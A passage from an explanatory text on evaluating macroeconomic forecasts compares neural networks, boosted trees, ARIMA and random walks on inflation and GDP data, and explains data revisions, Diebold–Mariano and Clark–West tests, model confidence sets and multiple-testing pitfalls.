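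| Method | 1 quarter ahead, pre-COVID | 1 quarter ahead, post-COVID | 4 quarters ahead, pre-COVID | 4 quarters ahead, post-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Linear regression on selected lags | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| ARIMA | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1.43 | 0.91 |
| Random walk | 1.07 | 0.76 | 3.04 | 1.44 |

Each figure rests on four to six forecasts. With six independent forecasts, chance typically moves an RMSE by about 29%, so most of these gaps mean little. The labels are also misleading at the four-quarter horizon. The first of the six "pre-COVID" forecasts is for the last quarter of 2019, so the last must be for early 2021, and four of the six target quarters fall after the outbreak. The split seems to be based on when each forecast was made, which would explain why ARIMA's error looks so much larger "before" the pandemic.

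A forecaster in 2019 could not have known which model would be most accurate over the next few years. Chen and colleagues therefore took a weighted average of three forecasts, from SARIMA, from boosted trees on price data and from boosted trees on macroeconomic data, and updated the weights each month. Once the month's inflation figure is published, the procedure multiplies each method's weight by exp(−0.5 × its absolute error) and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If three methods start with equal weights and miss by 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 points, the weight of the least accurate one drops from 33% to 29%. The procedure also spreads 2% of the total weight evenly across the methods, so that a method can regain weight after a period of large errors. This combination was about as accurate as SARIMA before 2020 and had a lower average absolute error at all 24 horizons afterwards.

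### Data as they stood at the time

In April 2022, US statisticians reported that GDP had shrunk at an annual rate of 1.4% in the first quarter. They revised the figure to 1.5% in May and 1.6% in June. As with the leading indicators, a test on today's revised figures can therefore overstate the models' accuracy.

Seasonal adjustment can leak information in the same way, because statisticians estimate seasonal patterns partly from later data. Chen and colleagues used unadjusted series to avoid this, and they note that Medeiros and colleagues used adjusted ones.

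Agyekum and Obese (*Forecasting in the Fog*, 2026) measured how much data revisions affect forecasts of US inflation. They trained eight models twice, once on the figures available at each date and once on revised figures, and forecast year-on-year consumer price inflation 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. The target was the final figure both times. The nine predictors were the latest three inflation rates, unemployment and its gap from a five-year average, payroll growth, GDP growth, PCE inflation, and the gap between ten-year and two-year interest rates. The table gives the RMSE in percentage points for six of the models.

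| Model | 3 months, real-time | 3 months, revised | 6 months, real-time | 6 months, revised | 12 months, real-time | 12 months, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.809 | 0.805 | 1.292 | 1.290 | 2.141 | 2.144 |
| AR(1) | 0.831 | 0.829 | 1.377 | 1.378 | 2.014 | 2.015 |
| Phillips curve | 0.839 | 0.839 | 1.400 | 1.407 | 1.936 | 1.938 |
| Linear regression, all predictors | 0.971 | 0.900 | 1.731 | 1.429 | 2.170 | 1.776 |
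| Random forest | 0.917 | 0.896 | 1.275 | 1.312 | 1.906 | 1.801 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.871 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.936 | 1.304 | 1.451 |

At three months, the random walk beat every other model on both versions of the data. It also came closest to the peak of the surge, 8.98% in June 2022, missing by 0.4 points, compared with 1.1 for gradient boosting and 1.7 for the random forest. Agyekum and Obese date the peak to March 2022, when the models made these forecasts. At six and twelve months, gradient boosting was far ahead.

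That lead needs checking because gradient boosting's error grew by only 4% between three and six months, while the errors of the other seven models grew by 27% to 78%. Agyekum's Canadian study had a similar oddity, which could be explained by training on outcomes not yet known when the forecast was made. The evidence for that explanation is weaker here, since the random forest's errors did grow.

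Data revisions made almost no difference to models that use only inflation and unemployment. They seem to matter for the linear regression, which was 22% less accurate on real-time data at twelve months, but a data problem probably exaggerates the effect. Agyekum and Obese report that revisions to year-on-year PCE inflation average +1.4 points with a standard deviation of 3.2, which is far too large for a price index. They also report that revisions to GDP growth average −1.8 points, and they link the largest, of 15.1 points, to a 2023 update of the national accounts.

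The likely cause is a change of base year. Every few years, statisticians choose a later year in which the price index equals 100, which lowers the whole index. If the index was 120 a year ago on the old base and is 114 now on the new one, comparing the two gives a 5% fall in prices, even if prices rose. For real GDP, a later base year raises the level, so the same comparison gives a false boom. Both average revisions have the signs these errors would produce. The PCE figures are also about what one would expect if a sixth of the months were wrong by eight or nine points and the rest hardly changed.

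Errors in the real-time PCE series would undermine the study's most striking result. PCE inflation was the random forest's most important predictor on revised data but had almost no importance on real-time data. Agyekum and Obese take this as a sign that its importance comes from hindsight, but the forest may have given the real-time series little weight because it was corrupted. The errors would strengthen their main conclusion, that revisions barely affect accuracy, because the real-time models did nearly as well despite them.

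### The Diebold–Mariano test

A lower RMSE may be luck. Diebold and Mariano (1995) proposed what became the standard test. For each date, it takes the difference between the two forecasts' squared errors:

dₜ = e₁ₜ² − e₂ₜ²

It then divides the average difference d̄ by its standard error:

DM = d̄ / √(V/N)

V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₕ₋₁)

N is the number of forecasts, γ₀ is the variance of dₜ, and γₖ is its covariance with its own value k periods earlier. If the two methods are equally accurate, DM lies between −1.96 and 1.96 in about 95% of large samples. For small samples, Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997) multiply DM by

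√((N + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/N)/N)

and compare the result with the t distribution.

In the earlier four-month example, the autoregression missed by 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 points and the forest by 0.2 every month. The differences in squared error are −0.03, −0.03, 0.05 and 0.21, with mean 0.05 and variance 0.0096. DM is 0.05/√(0.0096/4), or about 1.02, and the small-sample correction reduces it to 0.88. The p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least this large between equally accurate methods, is 0.44. The forest's RMSE was a third lower, but the difference in accuracy is not statistically significant.

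The γ terms are needed because forecasts more than one step ahead overlap. Twelve-month forecasts made in January and February share eleven months of shocks, so if one is badly wrong, the other usually is too. If the errors are sums of twelve independent monthly shocks, V is about eight times γ₀, and the 204 twelve-month forecasts in *Forecasting in the Fog* contain about as much information as 25 independent ones.

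As a result, large gains can fail the significance test. Gradient boosting's RMSE was 35% lower than the Phillips curve's at six months (p = 0.097) and 33% lower at twelve months (p = 0.224). The two methods may still differ in accuracy, but 2007–2026 contains too few separate episodes to tell. Agyekum and Obese did not test gradient boosting against the random walk, which was the stronger opponent at three and six months.

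The formula can also fail. Agyekum and Obese got a DM statistic of about 394,000 in one comparison, which they rightly disregard. They attribute it to nearly identical errors in the two sets of forecasts. It is more likely that V came out negative and the software replaced it with a tiny positive number. V can be negative because the formula gives every covariance full weight, and giving the more distant covariances smaller weights prevents this.

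### When one model contains the other

An autoregression with ten added predictors reduces to the plain autoregression when the ten added coefficients are zero, so the two models are nested. If the predictors are useless, the larger model should forecast less accurately, because estimating the extra coefficients adds noise. Equal accuracy would then be evidence that the predictors contain information. The standard DM test is also not valid for nested models, as in the euro-area tests with added factors. Clark and McCracken (2001) derived the statistic's distribution for this case.

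Clark and West (2007) proposed a simpler correction, which subtracts the average squared gap between the two forecasts from the larger model's squared error:

fₜ = e₁ₜ² − [e₂ₜ² − (ŷ₁ₜ − ŷ₂ₜ)²]

Here model 1 is the smaller one. In the earlier example with ten informative predictors, the benchmark's mean squared error is 1.00 and the larger model's is 0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045. The forecasts differ by the predictors' real signal (0.05) plus estimation noise (0.095), so the average squared gap is 0.145. The average of fₜ is

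1.00 − (1.045 − 0.145) = 0.10

A positive average favours the larger model, although its forecasts have a 2% higher RMSE. If the predictors were useless, the average would be zero. The Clark–West test therefore shows whether the predictors would help a forecaster who knew their true coefficients. A paper can correctly report a significant Clark–West result next to an RMSE ratio above 1, which means the larger model's forecasts were less accurate than the benchmark's.

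### The model confidence set

The Diebold–Mariano test compares two methods at a time. For larger groups, Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011) developed the model confidence set, which works by elimination:

1. Test whether all the models are equally accurate.
2. If the test rejects this, drop the model with the worst record relative to the others.
3. Repeat until the test no longer rejects.

At the 10% level, the set of surviving models contains the best model with a probability of at least 90% in large samples. Suppose the first test compares an LSTM, a random forest, an autoregression and an ARIMA model, and its p-value of 0.01 leads to the LSTM's removal. The second test has a p-value of 0.06, so the forest is removed. The last test, between the autoregression and ARIMA, has a p-value of 0.35, so both stay. At the 5% level, the forest would have stayed too. Each model's p-value is the largest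 from any test up to and including the one that removes it, so the forest's is 0.06, which is not the probability that the forest is best.

Berben and colleagues report that the average p-values in the US study by Medeiros and colleagues were 0.95 for the random forest and 0.77 for ridge regression. The forest had the better record, but at most horizons the test did not reject the hypothesis that ridge regression was just as accurate. On the Dutch data, ridge regression had the higher p-value for every series except industrial goods.

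### How many tests?

A test at the 5% level finds a difference between two equally accurate methods about one time in twenty. Across m independent tests of such methods, the chance of at least one false result is 1 − 0.95ᵐ.

| Tests | Chance of at least one false result at 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 12 | 46% | 72% |
| 36 | 84% | 98% |

Agyekum and Obese ran 36 tests, twelve of them between a machine-learning model and the Phillips curve. Their only valid p-value below 0.10 was 0.097, for gradient boosting at six months. Chance alone would produce about one such result in twelve tests. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, which here would require a p-value below 0.008.

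The Dutch study compares about 60 models with the benchmark on four inflation series at twelve horizons, which makes nearly 2,900 tests at the 10% level. If every model were as accurate as the benchmark, about 290 tests would be significant by chance, half of them in the models' favour. These false wins would come in clusters, because neighbouring horizons and similar models share errors. Wins at six adjacent horizons are therefore much weaker evidence than six independent wins. Berben and colleagues also report model confidence sets, which account for the number of models.

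Choosing the best of many models inflates its measured accuracy as well. In the earlier example with five equally accurate benchmarks, the best one looked nearly 6% better than it was. With 60 models, it would look nearly 12% better.

Selective reporting of datasets has the same effect. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) describes a researcher who tests five models on ten datasets and reports only the datasets on which the favoured model does best. If the five models are equally good, the favoured one has about a one-in-three chance of ranking first on at least three of the ten datasets, and a paper that reports only three could then show it winning on all of them.

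Looking for the years in which a method works is another way of running many tests. The Diebold–Mariano test averages over the whole period, so it can miss a method that helps only after large shocks. But a researcher who studies the errors first and then tests the best-looking years will nearly always find an apparent gain. Chen and colleagues' scan test accounts for this search. It examines every interval of 6 to 12 months between 2007 and 2024 at each of 24 horizons, 34,776 combinations in all, and records the largest gain. To estimate how large a gain could arise by chance, it subtracts the average from the monthly differences in error, then 4,999 times multiplies the results by random numbers and searches all the combinations again. The real gain counts only if it exceeds 95% of the simulated ones.

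The forecasts based on price microdata passed this test against both SARIMA and the macroeconomic forecasts, so Chen and colleagues included them in their combination. But they ran the test on the full period up to November 2024, including the surge. A forecaster in 2019 would not have had those results when deciding whether to include price microdata.
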